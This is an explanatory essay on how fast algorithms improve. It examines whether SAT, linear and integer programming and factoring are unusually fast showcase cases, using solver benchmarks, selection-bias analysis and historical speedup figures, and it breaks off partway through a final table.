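# Are SAT, linear programming and factoring typical of how fast algorithms improve?

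## What counts as an algorithm getting faster

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a stated problem, such as putting a list of names in order. Computing gets faster when machines carry out more steps per second or when someone finds a procedure that needs fewer steps. Researchers call gains from better procedures algorithmic progress, and many believe it has roughly matched hardware progress. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology went further and wrote that in many areas algorithmic gains had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council relied on data from a single example, linear solvers.

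Sceptics of the optimistic view make three claims, which are easy to run together:

- The famous examples, mainly Boolean satisfiability, linear programming and integer factoring, improved unusually fast.
- The typical algorithm improves more slowly than hardware.
- The software that people actually use gets slower over time.

None of these implies the others. The famous examples, called showcase domains from here on, could be exceptional even if the typical algorithm kept pace with hardware. Both could also have improved while the average office program got worse.

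The answer matters especially to people who forecast artificial intelligence. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reasoned that once the most capable minds are software, they may improve as quickly as their algorithms can. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, then an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, might take half a year to five years as well. Grace did not treat historical rates as a direct forecast, since advanced AI would probably bring more productive researchers and more investment, and she warned that many of her estimates were likely to be optimistic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still cites linear programming, SAT solving and game playing, along with deep learning, as evidence that algorithms matter about as much as Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number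 of components on a chip. Software also features in arguments against early human-level AI. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that such AI would not arrive by 2045, and the first step of his argument, as AI Impacts summarizes it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, is that it needs software as well as hardware.

### The problems themselves

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give this small example:

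(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies all four brackets, so the answer is yes. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰, too many to try one by one. Engineers translate practical questions into this form, such as whether a chip design can ever reach a faulty state.

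Linear programming (LP) means maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity under linear limits. Suppose a workshop earns 5 on each desk and 4 on each cabinet. A desk takes 6 hours of labour and 1 litre of varnish, a cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 litres, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 litres. It earns the most, 21, by making 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets.

Mixed integer programming (MIP, or MILP where everything else is linear) also requires some or all of the quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Rounding down the workshop's fractional plan gives 3 desks and 1 cabinet, which earn 19, but the best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, which earns 20. The standard method, branch-and-bound, first solves the problem with fractions allowed. For the workshop, it then splits the problem into a case with at most 1 cabinet and a case with at least 2, solves each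 as an ordinary linear program, and splits again wherever a fraction remains. This takes five subproblems, or nodes, for the workshop, but can take hundreds of thousands for industrial models.

Integer factoring means finding the whole numbers that multiply to a given number. For 8,051 the answer is 83 × 97. Trial division, which tests the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on in order, finds 83 on its 23rd attempt. Fermat's method, which searches for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, succeeds on its first attempt because 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). But trial division needs fewer attempts on 8,061, which is 3 × 2,687. It succeeds on its second attempt, while Fermat's method needs 1,256.

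### Counting steps

Each of these examples is an instance, which is one concrete case of a problem. A solver is a program that solves instances of one kind of problem. An algorithm family is the set of all algorithms that solve the same stated problem. For example, Sherry and Thompson list 18 algorithms in the "comparison sorting" family, including merge sort and bubble sort.

To compare algorithms in a family without running them, computer scientists count steps as a function of the input size n. A simple way of alphabetising file names might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, which is 500,500 for 1,000 names. Because the n² term dominates as n grows, computer scientists usually drop the smaller term and the multiplier 0.5, called the leading constant, and write the method's asymptotic complexity as O(n²). Merge sort has complexity O(n log n). The table shows how much moving from n² to n log n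 saves, with logarithms to base 2 and leading constants of 1.

| Input size n | n² steps | n log n steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000-fold |

On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the time for the larger job drops from 17 minutes to a fiftieth of a second. The same discovery can be a modest gain or an enormous one, depending on the size of the job. Leading constants matter too. If each n log n step took a hundred times as long as an n² step, the new method would be no faster at n = 1,000 but still 500 times faster at n = 1,000,000.

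Complexity normally describes the worst case, the hardest possible input of a given size. This spares researchers from guessing which inputs people will bring, but a count of worst-case improvements can miss a great deal of practical progress. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that a method for solving every instance in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n) could be used to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check in polynomial time too. Nobody has found such a method, but solvers can handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables because those formulas are far from the worst case. MIP solvers also do much better on some problems than on others. According to the review *Operational Research* (2023), researchers routinely solved real models with thousands of variables by the end of the 1990s, but in 1999 Cornuéjols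 and Dawande found a family of "market split" problems that were especially hard for the same techniques.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms

The alternative is to run programs and time them. A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one for the same task. When both the machine and the program have changed, the total speedup splits into two factors that multiply:

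total speedup = (old program on old machine ÷ old program on new machine) × (old program on new machine ÷ new program on new machine)

The first ratio measures the speedup from hardware, and the second measures the combined speedup from the algorithm and the quality of its code. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, separated the two for the main commercial solvers. They estimated a speedup of about 20 times from hardware and, from algorithms, about 9 times for LP and 50 times for MILP, for totals of roughly 180 and 1,000 times.

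Speedups on individual instances vary widely around these averages. The team ran a selection of instances with old solvers on a Pentium III and with new solvers on a modern processor, and total speedups ranged from 33 to 43,725. On the modern machine, old and new solvers take about the same time on the instance with the smallest speedup, so nearly all of its gain comes from hardware. The instance with the largest speedup went from 32 hours to under three seconds. The old solver worked through 28,354 branch-and-bound nodes and the new one finished at the first, a reduction that a faster chip could not have produced.

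The speedup also depends on the size of the model. In an earlier study of the CPLEX solver, which Koch and colleagues review, Robert Bixby found that LP solving sped up by an average factor of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001, but by a factor of over 20 for models with more than 500,000 rows.

An experimenter's time limit can matter even more. The old solvers fail on many instances, and a common convention is to record the time limit as their running time. If a new solver finishes an instance in 100 seconds and an old one never finishes, the recorded speedup is 36-fold under a one-hour limit and 864-fold under a 24-hour limit. On a standard MILP collection, Koch and colleagues got an average speedup of 37 with the one-hour limit and 335 with the 24-hour limit. They consider such figures easy to inflate, and their own factor of 50 covers only instances that both generations of solver could solve.

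The hardware and algorithm factors are also not independent. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new SAT solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019, with 200 instances and a limit of 900 seconds each. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 instances on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The newer hardware helped siege far more, so the step from Grasp to siege looks like a regression on the 1999 machine but progress on the 2019 one. The formula above always gives a correct total, but how it divides the credit between hardware and algorithms can depend on which machine is used to measure the algorithm factor.

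### The hardware baseline

To show that algorithms have improved faster than hardware, one also needs a rate for hardware. Sherry and Thompson use SPECInt, a benchmark of processor speed, with data from 1978 to 2017. Other writers use Moore's law, commonly read as a doubling every two years. The choice matters to the comparison. A speedup of S over t years corresponds to a yearly rate r = S^(1/t) − 1 and a doubling time of log 2 ÷ log(1 + r) years. The table applies these formulas to the solver results, treating the period as twenty years.

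| Source of gain | Factor over 20 years | Yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP algorithms | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Hardware, as measured on solver code | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| MILP algorithms | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| A doubling every two years | 1,024 | 41% | 2 years |

MILP algorithms improved clearly faster than the hardware that solvers ran on, but far more slowly than a doubling every two years. Chips gained components faster than they sped up old single-threaded code, partly because much of the later growth went into parallel cores, which give existing programs almost no automatic benefit. In Sherry and Thompson's survey of 113 algorithm families, the median rates of improvement were 6, 15 and 28 percent a year for inputs of a thousand, a million and a billion, which correspond to doubling times of about 12, 5 and 3 years.

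### Best method, best program, program in use

Much of the disagreement about how fast algorithms improve comes from comparing different things. One can track the best known method for a problem, the best available program, or the program that people run.

The best known method on paper may never become a program. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd published a matrix multiplication algorithm with a lower asymptotic complexity than any before it. To the best of Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, neither that algorithm nor its successors have been implemented, because the leading constants are so large. Similarly, the ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has performed satisfactorily. Researchers got their "astonishing computational results" by replacing it with versions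 of the older simplex algorithm, which lacks the guarantee. Programs can also improve without much new theory. The ninefold speedup in linear programming came over two decades in which, according to Koch and colleagues, theoretical progress was quite limited.

The solver figures above are for a "virtual best" solver, an imaginary program that uses whichever real solver is fastest on each instance. A customer who owns only one solver doesn't get this performance. In an earlier comparison of the three leading commercial solvers, average speeds were about equal, but on a single instance the fastest could be up to 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

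The program in use can lag much further behind. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 40 milliseconds with numpy, a standard numerical library for Python, and 130 to 140 seconds with a plain triple loop in Python. Both programs were available at the same time, but the numpy one was more than 3,000 times faster. At the yearly rate in the table, MILP algorithms would need about forty years to gain as much. At least for this task, knowing about the library can evidently matter more than decades of research.

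Complaints about slow software concern the last of these, the programs people use every day. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", better known as Wirth's law, under which programs grow slower and more bloated as processors get faster. He offered it as a reason to doubt predictions of superintelligent machines, but admitted that he was not being entirely fair, given the gains in speech recognition and large databases. His complaint is compatible with faster SAT solvers, which few people use regularly. Testing whether the showcase domains are exceptional requires comparing them with other problems, by best method or by best program. Surveys of complexity results can show only how the best known methods typically improve. For everyday software, the relevant test is to run successive versions of the same program on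 the same task and the same machine.

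## How SAT, linear programming and factoring became the standard examples

The most quoted number in this debate is 43,000. It comes from a box headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law" in *Designing a Digital Future*, the December 2010 report by the US President's council of advisors. The council got it from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher at the Zuse Institute in Berlin. By his account, a benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the day, but took about one minute in 2003. The council attributed this speedup of roughly 43 million times to a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors multiplied by a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms.

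The council called this "just one example". It wrote that algorithms for speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics had also improved greatly, but that the gain was hard to quantify because much of it was in quality rather than running time. It could quantify the gain for numerical algorithms, and it cited a second figure from Grötschel, an algorithmic speedup of about 30,000 times for mixed integer programming between 1991 and 2008.

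The report reviewed the federal government's computing research and recommended more of it. The box appears in a discussion of supercomputers, which warns against letting purchases of current machines "crowd out" the basic research behind the next ones. Three members of the working group that advised the council also wrote an essay with the same title as the report, *Designing a Digital Future* (Lazowska, Graham and Shaw, 2011), which begins with the question of why the government should invest in computing research at all. A large algorithmic speedup strongly supports the case for that investment, since it implies that research can deliver more computing power than buying hardware does. This is a reason to expect a striking number in the report, though not a reason to think the number is false.

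### What the planning model can show

Over 15 years, a 1,000-fold speedup from hardware works out to 1,000^(1/15), or about 1.6 times a year, and a 43,000-fold speedup from algorithms to about 2.0 times a year. The yearly factor for algorithms is only about 28 percent larger, but over 15 years that difference compounds to a factor of 43.

The measurement behind the figure seems to come from Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the CPLEX and Gurobi solvers. In his lecture *Solving Linear Programs*, Grötschel (2013) credits Bixby with much of the information and some of the slides. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) describes solving a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and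 the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, which makes the 2003 version about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 one.

The algorithm factor was therefore measured on fixed hardware. The 82 years appear to have been calculated, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 29,800 days, or just under 82 years. If so, the hardware factor was an estimate used in the calculation, and nobody timed the model on a 1988 machine. Bixby's slide also names the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex method, which dates from 1947, so the gain came from much better versions of an old method.

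Was the model typical? Earlier tests by Bixby and his co-authors, which Koch and colleagues review, allow a comparison over nearly the same years.

| Algorithmic speedup in linear programming | Period | Factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.0 |
| The planning model, later years only | 1997–2003 | about 90 | 2.1 |
| Average of 677 models | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
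| Models with more than 500,000 rows | 1997–2001 | over 20 | over 2.1 |

The planning model was nearly as large as the very largest models and improved at about the same pace. Better algorithms sped up the average model by around 23 percent a year in this period, while the planning model more than doubled in speed each year. From their wider tests, Bixby and his co-authors credited machines and algorithms with speedups of three orders of magnitude each, whereas on the planning model the speedup from algorithms was 43 times the speedup from machines.

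The choice of years also raises the measured rate of improvement. Bixby and Grötschel both recall a perception in the mid-1980s that linear programming software had gone about as far as it could, and Bixby reports little progress in its algorithms since 2004. The period from 1988 to 2003 covers almost exactly the years in between. If the solver had not improved on this model from 2003 to 2015, its average speedup from 1988 to 2015 would be about 1.5 times a year, down from 2.0.

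The model shows that better algorithms alone can make solving a large industrial problem tens of thousands of times faster, but it can't establish the average speedup or how much speedups vary.

The council's second figure is based on many more models. In his slides, Bixby reports a speedup of 29,530 times between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, measured on 1,852 mixed integer models from real applications. He removed 559 easy models before the test, which probably raised the average, since harder models tend to gain more. Even so, a speedup of about 1.8 to 1.9 times a year across 1,852 models is far better evidence than 2.0 times a year on one model.

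### How the figure spread

Retellings soon left out the planning model. In *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, the contributor Relic of the Future (2010) wrote that hardware had increased calculation speed about 1,000-fold over 15 years and algorithms had increased it over 43,000-fold. The summary mentions neither the model nor linear programming, so it reads as a statement about computing in general. An early comment brought up "more bloated GUI libraries", meaning the code that draws windows and buttons.

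Newspaper coverage stretched the claim to other fields. *Smarter, Not Faster, Is the Future of Computing Research*, a news item from the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE), quotes the *New York Times* on the report as saying that algorithms had mattered more than faster computers in speech recognition, translation and logistics planning. The council had declined to give a number for these applications. UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes a March 2011 *Times* article in which Ed Lazowska, a co-chair of the working group, said that algorithmic gains made those of Moore's law "look trivial".

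The figure entered the argument over AI in October 2011, when the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied to Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, who had disputed his forecasts. *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) lists the usual criticisms of his work and uses the council's passage against one of them, that hardware may grow exponentially while software is "stuck in the mud". The passage is a fair answer to the claim that software never gets faster. It is a much weaker answer to Allen's argument, which, as AI Impacts summarizes it, is that human-level AI needs either a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen's doubt was about getting a working program in the first place, whereas linear programming had a working algorithm in 1947 and the later progress consisted of making it faster.

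In 2012, an answer to *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a question on the website Skeptics Stack Exchange, called the circulating version a misquote and the original passage "far less exciting". Even a draft survey by critics of the claim, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, omits the words "in many areas" when it quotes the council as writing that algorithmic gains "have vastly exceeded" those from processors. The published version restores those words.

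Even so, people kept repeating Grötschel's figures. *Algorithms Outpace Moore's Law for AI*, a 2018 blog post, quotes an article in the trade publication *EE Times* that repeats them and adds a comparison by Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT. In his comparison, better algorithms made mixed integer solvers 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013, while the fastest supercomputers sped up by a "meager" 320,000 times. These factors are equivalent to 1.83 and 1.78 times a year, so the two rates are nearly equal. The post then raises the possibility that AI might arrive much sooner than expected.

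### Grace's six domains

In 2013, Grace published the first broad attempt to look beyond single examples, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She wanted to forecast AI, so besides the speed of progress, she asked whether it is smooth or comes in jumps, whether it slows down, and how much of it comes from large insights rather than later tinkering.

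She described the result as a collection of "first glances", focused on areas where improvement is easy to measure. She did not run old programs herself, though she recommended that somebody should. Her data came from competition results, rating lists for chess and Go programs, public records of factored numbers, government evaluations of speech recognition, and researchers' own slides and talks. She estimated the contribution of algorithms by subtracting a rough allowance for hardware from overall progress. She mostly had to leave out inputs such as researchers' time, because they are harder to find out than results.

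| Domain | Progress that Grace reports | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year in competitions, much faster in retrospective comparisons | Competition results and one researcher's historical timings |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess and one handicap stone in Go, with roughly half of each due to hardware | Rating lists, tournaments and expert estimates |
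| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year, hardware share unclear | Public records |
| Physics simulations | About half due to hardware | A report that argued for funding |
| Operations research | Speed of some mixed integer solvers doubled every year, other results uneven | Solver makers' tests, talks and a scheduling benchmark |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with recent jumps in vision | Public evaluations and researchers' impressions |

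Her main conclusion was that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. That is much less than "vastly exceeded", and it is a rough judgement across very different domains. A solver that doubles in speed every year improves far faster than hardware does by most measures, while one that gains 10 percent a year improves much more slowly. She did not separate the two kinds of gain for factoring.

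The physics evidence is the weakest of the six. It is mainly a chart of magnetic fusion simulations from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, which the US Department of Energy's Office of Science published in 2004. The chart shows effective computing speed over time, with a straight line for hardware and other lines that seem to stand for improvements in particular applications. Taken at face value, it shows software contributing about as much as hardware. Grace noted that the chart came with little explanation and that its makers probably chose examples that showed progress, because they apparently wanted to encourage support for such simulations.

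The same report contains a claim of an even larger speedup than Grötschel's. It concerns simulations of model spin systems, which are grids of idealized magnets that physicists use to study how materials change state. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have made these simulations 1,000 times faster, and better theory and algorithms contributed a further factor of ten million. That is about 1.3 times a year from hardware and 1.9 times a year from algorithms. The algorithmic rate is slightly below that of the planning model, and the total speedup is far larger only because the period is ten years longer.

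Grace acknowledged that somebody had selected the physics simulations after the fact to show gains from software, that mixed integer programming had drawn attention because of its speedups, and that the retrospective SAT comparisons used problems chosen afterwards. She thought Grötschel's planning model was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Her announcement on the forum LessWrong repeated the main caveats next to the results.

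In her acknowledgements, she thanks people who pointed her to information or helped her interpret it, including Grötschel, Lazowska, David Keyes (who led the simulation report) and João Marques-Silva (who supplied the historical SAT timings). Asking experts is a sensible way to get the details right, but it also makes it likely that the examples they already like to cite will reappear in the next survey.

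### Four kinds of selection

Grace warned that the problems that come to mind first may be the ones where progress has been unusually fast or unusually slow. She advised readers to consider authors' motives, to trust competitions over retrospective analyses, and to prefer problems that someone singled out before much progress had been made. She wrote that in many cases readers should treat the estimates as optimistic rather than representative. Her warnings cover four mechanisms that bias an estimate in different ways.

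**Choosing winners afterwards** means looking back over many cases and reporting those that improved most. The cases can be problems, instances or periods. SAT is a clear example of choosing instances. Grace found that solvers got 5 to 15 percent faster a year in competition results, which organizers collect without knowing how much faster the solvers will be. Marques-Silva, who co-wrote the early solver Grasp, selected his instances to illustrate fast progress. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, a speedup of about 5.6 times a year, though Grace could not identify the hardware. Marques-Silva's list also includes a formula that no solver could solve during that period, so its speedup can't be computed.

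**Choosing what is easy to measure** can bias the selection even when no one wishes to impress. The council openly chose this way when it turned from speech and translation to numerical algorithms because it could quantify them. The bias arises if measurable qualities improve faster than others. Grace thought this likely, particularly where researchers use the measure to guide their work. Her example was voice recognition, where accuracy under fixed conditions is easy to track but the range of conditions in which a program works well is not, though users care about both.

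**Advocacy** gives an author a reason to prefer a striking case. The council's report and the simulation report both asked for research money, and companies that sell solvers have an obvious interest in large speedups. Advocacy affects an estimate mostly through the other mechanisms, because an advocate has to find a striking case first. Motive is still a useful warning sign, because readers can usually see who wrote a document and why, but seldom see the cases the writer left out.

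**Benchmarks that attract effort** are different, because the progress they produce can be real. A public contest draws talented people, algorithms for the problem improve quickly, and the measured rate is accurate. The error comes from applying that rate to problems without a contest. A benchmark can also mislead about its own problem if developers tune their programs to the published instances. Grace could partly check for this because the SAT competitions generate new random formulas each year, which nobody can tune for individually. Progress was greater on those than on the industrial and handcrafted formulas, and she concluded that tuning was probably not a big effect.

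#### Which mechanisms apply to which problem

Linear programming suffers from all four, but mostly in the choice of the planning model and its period. The problem itself became famous for its commercial value. In his 2013 lecture, Grötschel called linear programming the most important mathematical development of the 20th century from a commercial point of view, and oil companies were paying for it by about 1960. Someone ranking problems by economic value would have chosen it long before anyone knew how fast it would improve, but would still have got an unusually active field, because valuable problems attract companies that compete on speed. Mixed integer programming is a worse case, since by Grace's account its speedups brought it to notice.

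The evidence on SAT is mixed, so it matters which figure an author cites. Computer scientists considered the problem central because it is NP-complete, and a proof of difficulty gives little reason to expect fast progress. SAT became known as a success later, through retrospective tables like Marques-Silva's, which are badly biased because the winners were chosen in hindsight. The competition results mostly avoid that bias, but they are still affected by developers working to do well on the benchmarks, since the competitions have focused them on the same measurable goal since 2002.

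Factoring is the least suspect of the three. From 1991 to 2007, the encryption company RSA ran a public challenge to factor numbers it had published. It chose the numbers before anyone had factored them, and people followed the results because much encryption depends on factoring being hard. Picking successes in hindsight therefore explains little of why factoring became a standard example, and advocacy for algorithms research explains hardly more. The challenge did attract effort, though, and progress is easy to measure by the number of digits. A bigger problem is that record-setters used far more computing time on later numbers, roughly ten thousand times more over two decades by Grace's estimate, so we can't tell from the records alone how much the algorithms improved.

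### Using an optimistic sample

Grace gave two reasons for thinking that these biases did not make her data useless. The weaker is that a trend that holds robustly across a range of cases probably continues outside it. But in all six domains somebody had tracked progress for years, usually because many people cared about the result, so agreement among them is weak evidence about problems where nobody tracked it. The agreement is also limited, since the SAT competitions and the mixed integer solvers showed very different rates of improvement.

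The stronger reason is that an optimistic sample gives a better view of the high end of progress, as long as readers interpret it that way. Her headline result, that the favoured examples gained 50 to 100 percent as much from algorithms as from hardware, is then something like an upper estimate, and a typical problem probably gained less. The high end may even be more relevant to her purpose, because AI research attracts the same money, competition and public benchmarks that made those examples improve so quickly.

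## Old and new solvers tested against each other

It is unclear how much of the 43,000-fold speedup on Grötschel's planning model came from the choice of example. Researchers can estimate this better by running successive solvers on the same problems or on the same machine. Researchers still have to choose the problems, the years and the time limit, but readers can see those choices and work out how much the result depends on them.

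### Two records of progress in SAT

The SAT competitions are the closest thing to a record compiled without hindsight. Grace examined the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, using 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one solver could solve. For each formula, she compared the fastest times in the two contests, which were two years apart. On average, the later time was 65 percent of the earlier one, so solvers became about 1.24 times as fast each year.

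This doesn't match Grace's summary, which gives 5 to 15 percent a year, and she does not explain the difference. The lower range fits 2007 to 2009, when the time to solve these formulas fell by 13 percent a year on unchanged hardware. From 2009 to 2011 it fell by 36 percent a year. By then the organizers had moved to newer processors with more memory, though Grace doubted that this explained the whole difference. For random formulas she found 12 percent a year at the easier end of each type and 29 percent at the harder end. The rate therefore varies even within the competitions, and 19 percent is roughly the middle of a wide range.

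Results for individual formulas varied far more than these averages. The ratio of later to earlier solving time was spread almost evenly between zero and one, and a few formulas took two to ten times as long as before. Solving times fell faster for harder formulas, by 24 percent a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds and 9 percent a year for those that had taken under a second.

Marques-Silva's hand-picked table of seven formulas, which Grace reprints, shows much larger speedups. The time to solve bf1355-638 fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times. Two other formulas went from over 3,000 seconds to 0.01, a speedup of more than 300,000 times. Only c6288 remained unsolved, despite a time limit of at least 3,000 seconds, and it was still unsolved in a second table of his, which runs to 2008.

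| | SAT competitions | Marques-Silva's first table |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2007–2011 | 1994–2001 |
| Formulas | 189 that recurred in consecutive contests | 7 that he picked to show progress |
| Hardware | Same in 2007 and 2009, newer in 2011 | Unknown |
| Result | 19% less time per year on average | From no solution at all to more than 300,000 times faster |

The two records differ in years, hardware and selection, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of selection alone. Hardware explains little of the 180,000-fold speedup. If machines doubled in speed every two years, they became about 11 times faster between 1994 and 2001, so the solvers account for a speedup of about 16,000 times.

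The period matters much more. The time for bf1355-638 had already dropped to 0.11 seconds by 1996, so nearly all of the gain came in the first two years. The next five years brought only another factor of 11. In the second table, the 1996 solver Grasp needs 0.02 seconds for this formula and the 2008 solver PicoSAT needs 0.03, so a comparison starting in 1996 would show no progress on it.

The clearest evidence of selection is in Marques-Silva's list, which compares solvers over the same years for every formula. Measured progress ranges from more than 300,000-fold to none. A solver that cut the time for c6288 from a century to a day would still have counted as a failure, so the test could have missed some progress. With that much spread in a single domain, a writer can find an example of spectacular progress or stagnation whether average progress was modest or rapid.

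### What made SAT solvers faster

Clause learning, which Grasp added, is a plausible cause of the jump between 1994 and 1996. Older solvers used backtracking. They guessed a value for one variable, followed the consequences, guessed again, and undid the latest guess when they reached a contradiction. When Grasp reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

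Suppose a formula has no solution with a true and b false, but the solver guesses the values of 20 unrelated variables before it discovers this. Plain backtracking may rediscover the contradiction for every combination of those values, up to about a million times. A solver with clause learning adds the clause (not a or b) and never tries a true with b false again.

In 2001 the solver Chaff improved branching, the choice of which variable to guess next. Grasp tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each guess, which took a lot of computation at every step. Chaff's rule, which favours variables involved in recent contradictions, needed much less computation. Chaff also found the consequences of each guess more efficiently. The next large step was simplification. In 2005 SatELite, a program that removes redundant variables and clauses before the search begins, helped its team win the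 competition by a big margin. From 2009, winning solvers also simplified the formula during the search.

Donald Knuth wrote solvers of each type in a uniform style and without special hardware tricks, so the ideas can be compared apart from differences in programming. Fichte and colleagues ran them on the same 200 formulas as their other solvers. On a 2019 machine, Knuth's backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. Simplification raised the backtracking solver's total to 45, but the clause-learning solver's only to 104. An idea's measured contribution therefore depends on what the solver can already do.

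### Old solvers on new machines, and the reverse

Knuth's programs were part of a side experiment in the Time Leap Challenge, in which Fichte and colleagues compared two virtual teams. Team HW ran three old solvers on a 2019 computer, and Team SW ran three recent solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. The table shows how many of the 200 formulas each solver solved.

| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
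|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Members of Team SW solved 94 formulas on average, and members of Team HW solved 80. Each team solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one member solved. The researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

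The averages also show that new hardware and new solvers strongly reinforce each other. The old solvers on the old machine solved 53 formulas. New hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. If we add the hardware first, it accounts for 27 of those formulas and the solvers account for 111. If we add the solvers first, they account for 41 and the hardware accounts for 97. Averaging the two orders gives about 76 for the solvers and 62 for the hardware, so algorithms contributed modestly more. These are counts of solved formulas, so they can't be converted into a yearly speedup.

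The choice of formulas also limits the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and recent competition sets because many of the formulas were too large for the 1999 machine. They needed problems on which both teams would have some success, which rules out cases where one kind of progress accounted for all the improvement.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *The SAT Museum*. They called the experiment "bogus" and pointed out that Fichte and colleagues had not checked whether the answers were correct. On one formula with no solution, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that a solution existed, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues counted nine conflicting answers for Team HW, excluding formulas that only zChaff had solved, and argued that correcting the errors would make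 Team SW look much better. Since old solvers seem to have got credit for wrong answers, the lead for algorithms is probably larger than in the published counts.

In a much bigger test of their own, Biere and colleagues repaired 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, including most competition winners, and ran them on identical 2016 processors with 2,000 formulas from six competitions held between 2002 and 2022. With minor exceptions, newer solvers solved more formulas from each competition. Solvers improved slowly in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years, including one with the introduction of simplification around 2005.

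The museum was partly a response to Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who wrote the solver Grasp and held that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. The results show that solvers had kept improving, but they do not rule out the weaker claim that nothing since has matched the jump of the 1990s.

Biere and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. All of them had a stake in the competitions as participants or organizers, and developers train new solvers on old competition formulas, a problem that is hard to remove even with formulas from six different years. Tests outside the competitions are therefore useful, but their results are mixed. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who used competition winners from 2016 to 2020 as components of programs for a related optimization problem. The winners did no better than MiniSat, a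 solver from 2003, except on two families of instances. But on another task, finding variables that have the same value in every solution, the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Users whose problems differ from those in the competitions may have gained much less than the competition results suggest.

### Linear programming after its famous period

Linear programming gives a cleaner comparison, because old solvers can usually finish the same models as new ones, given enough time and memory. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) reported that from 1988 to 2004 better algorithms made the solver CPLEX about 3,300 times faster, while machines became 1,600 times faster. He ran two versions of the simplex algorithm and the barrier method on each model, and counted the fastest of the three. The simplex algorithm moves along the edges of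 the set of permitted solutions, while the barrier method moves through its interior.

A 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar led to barrier methods and revived interest in the simplex algorithm, so Bixby's measurements begin just as a burst of new work was reaching commercial software. The standard algorithms barely improved after 2004, and Bixby's company, Gurobi, still reported little progress in slides from 2017.

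Koch and colleagues later compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020. The table shows both results as yearly rates.

| Linear programming | Algorithms | Per year | Hardware | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 3,300 times | 66% | 1,600 times | 59% |
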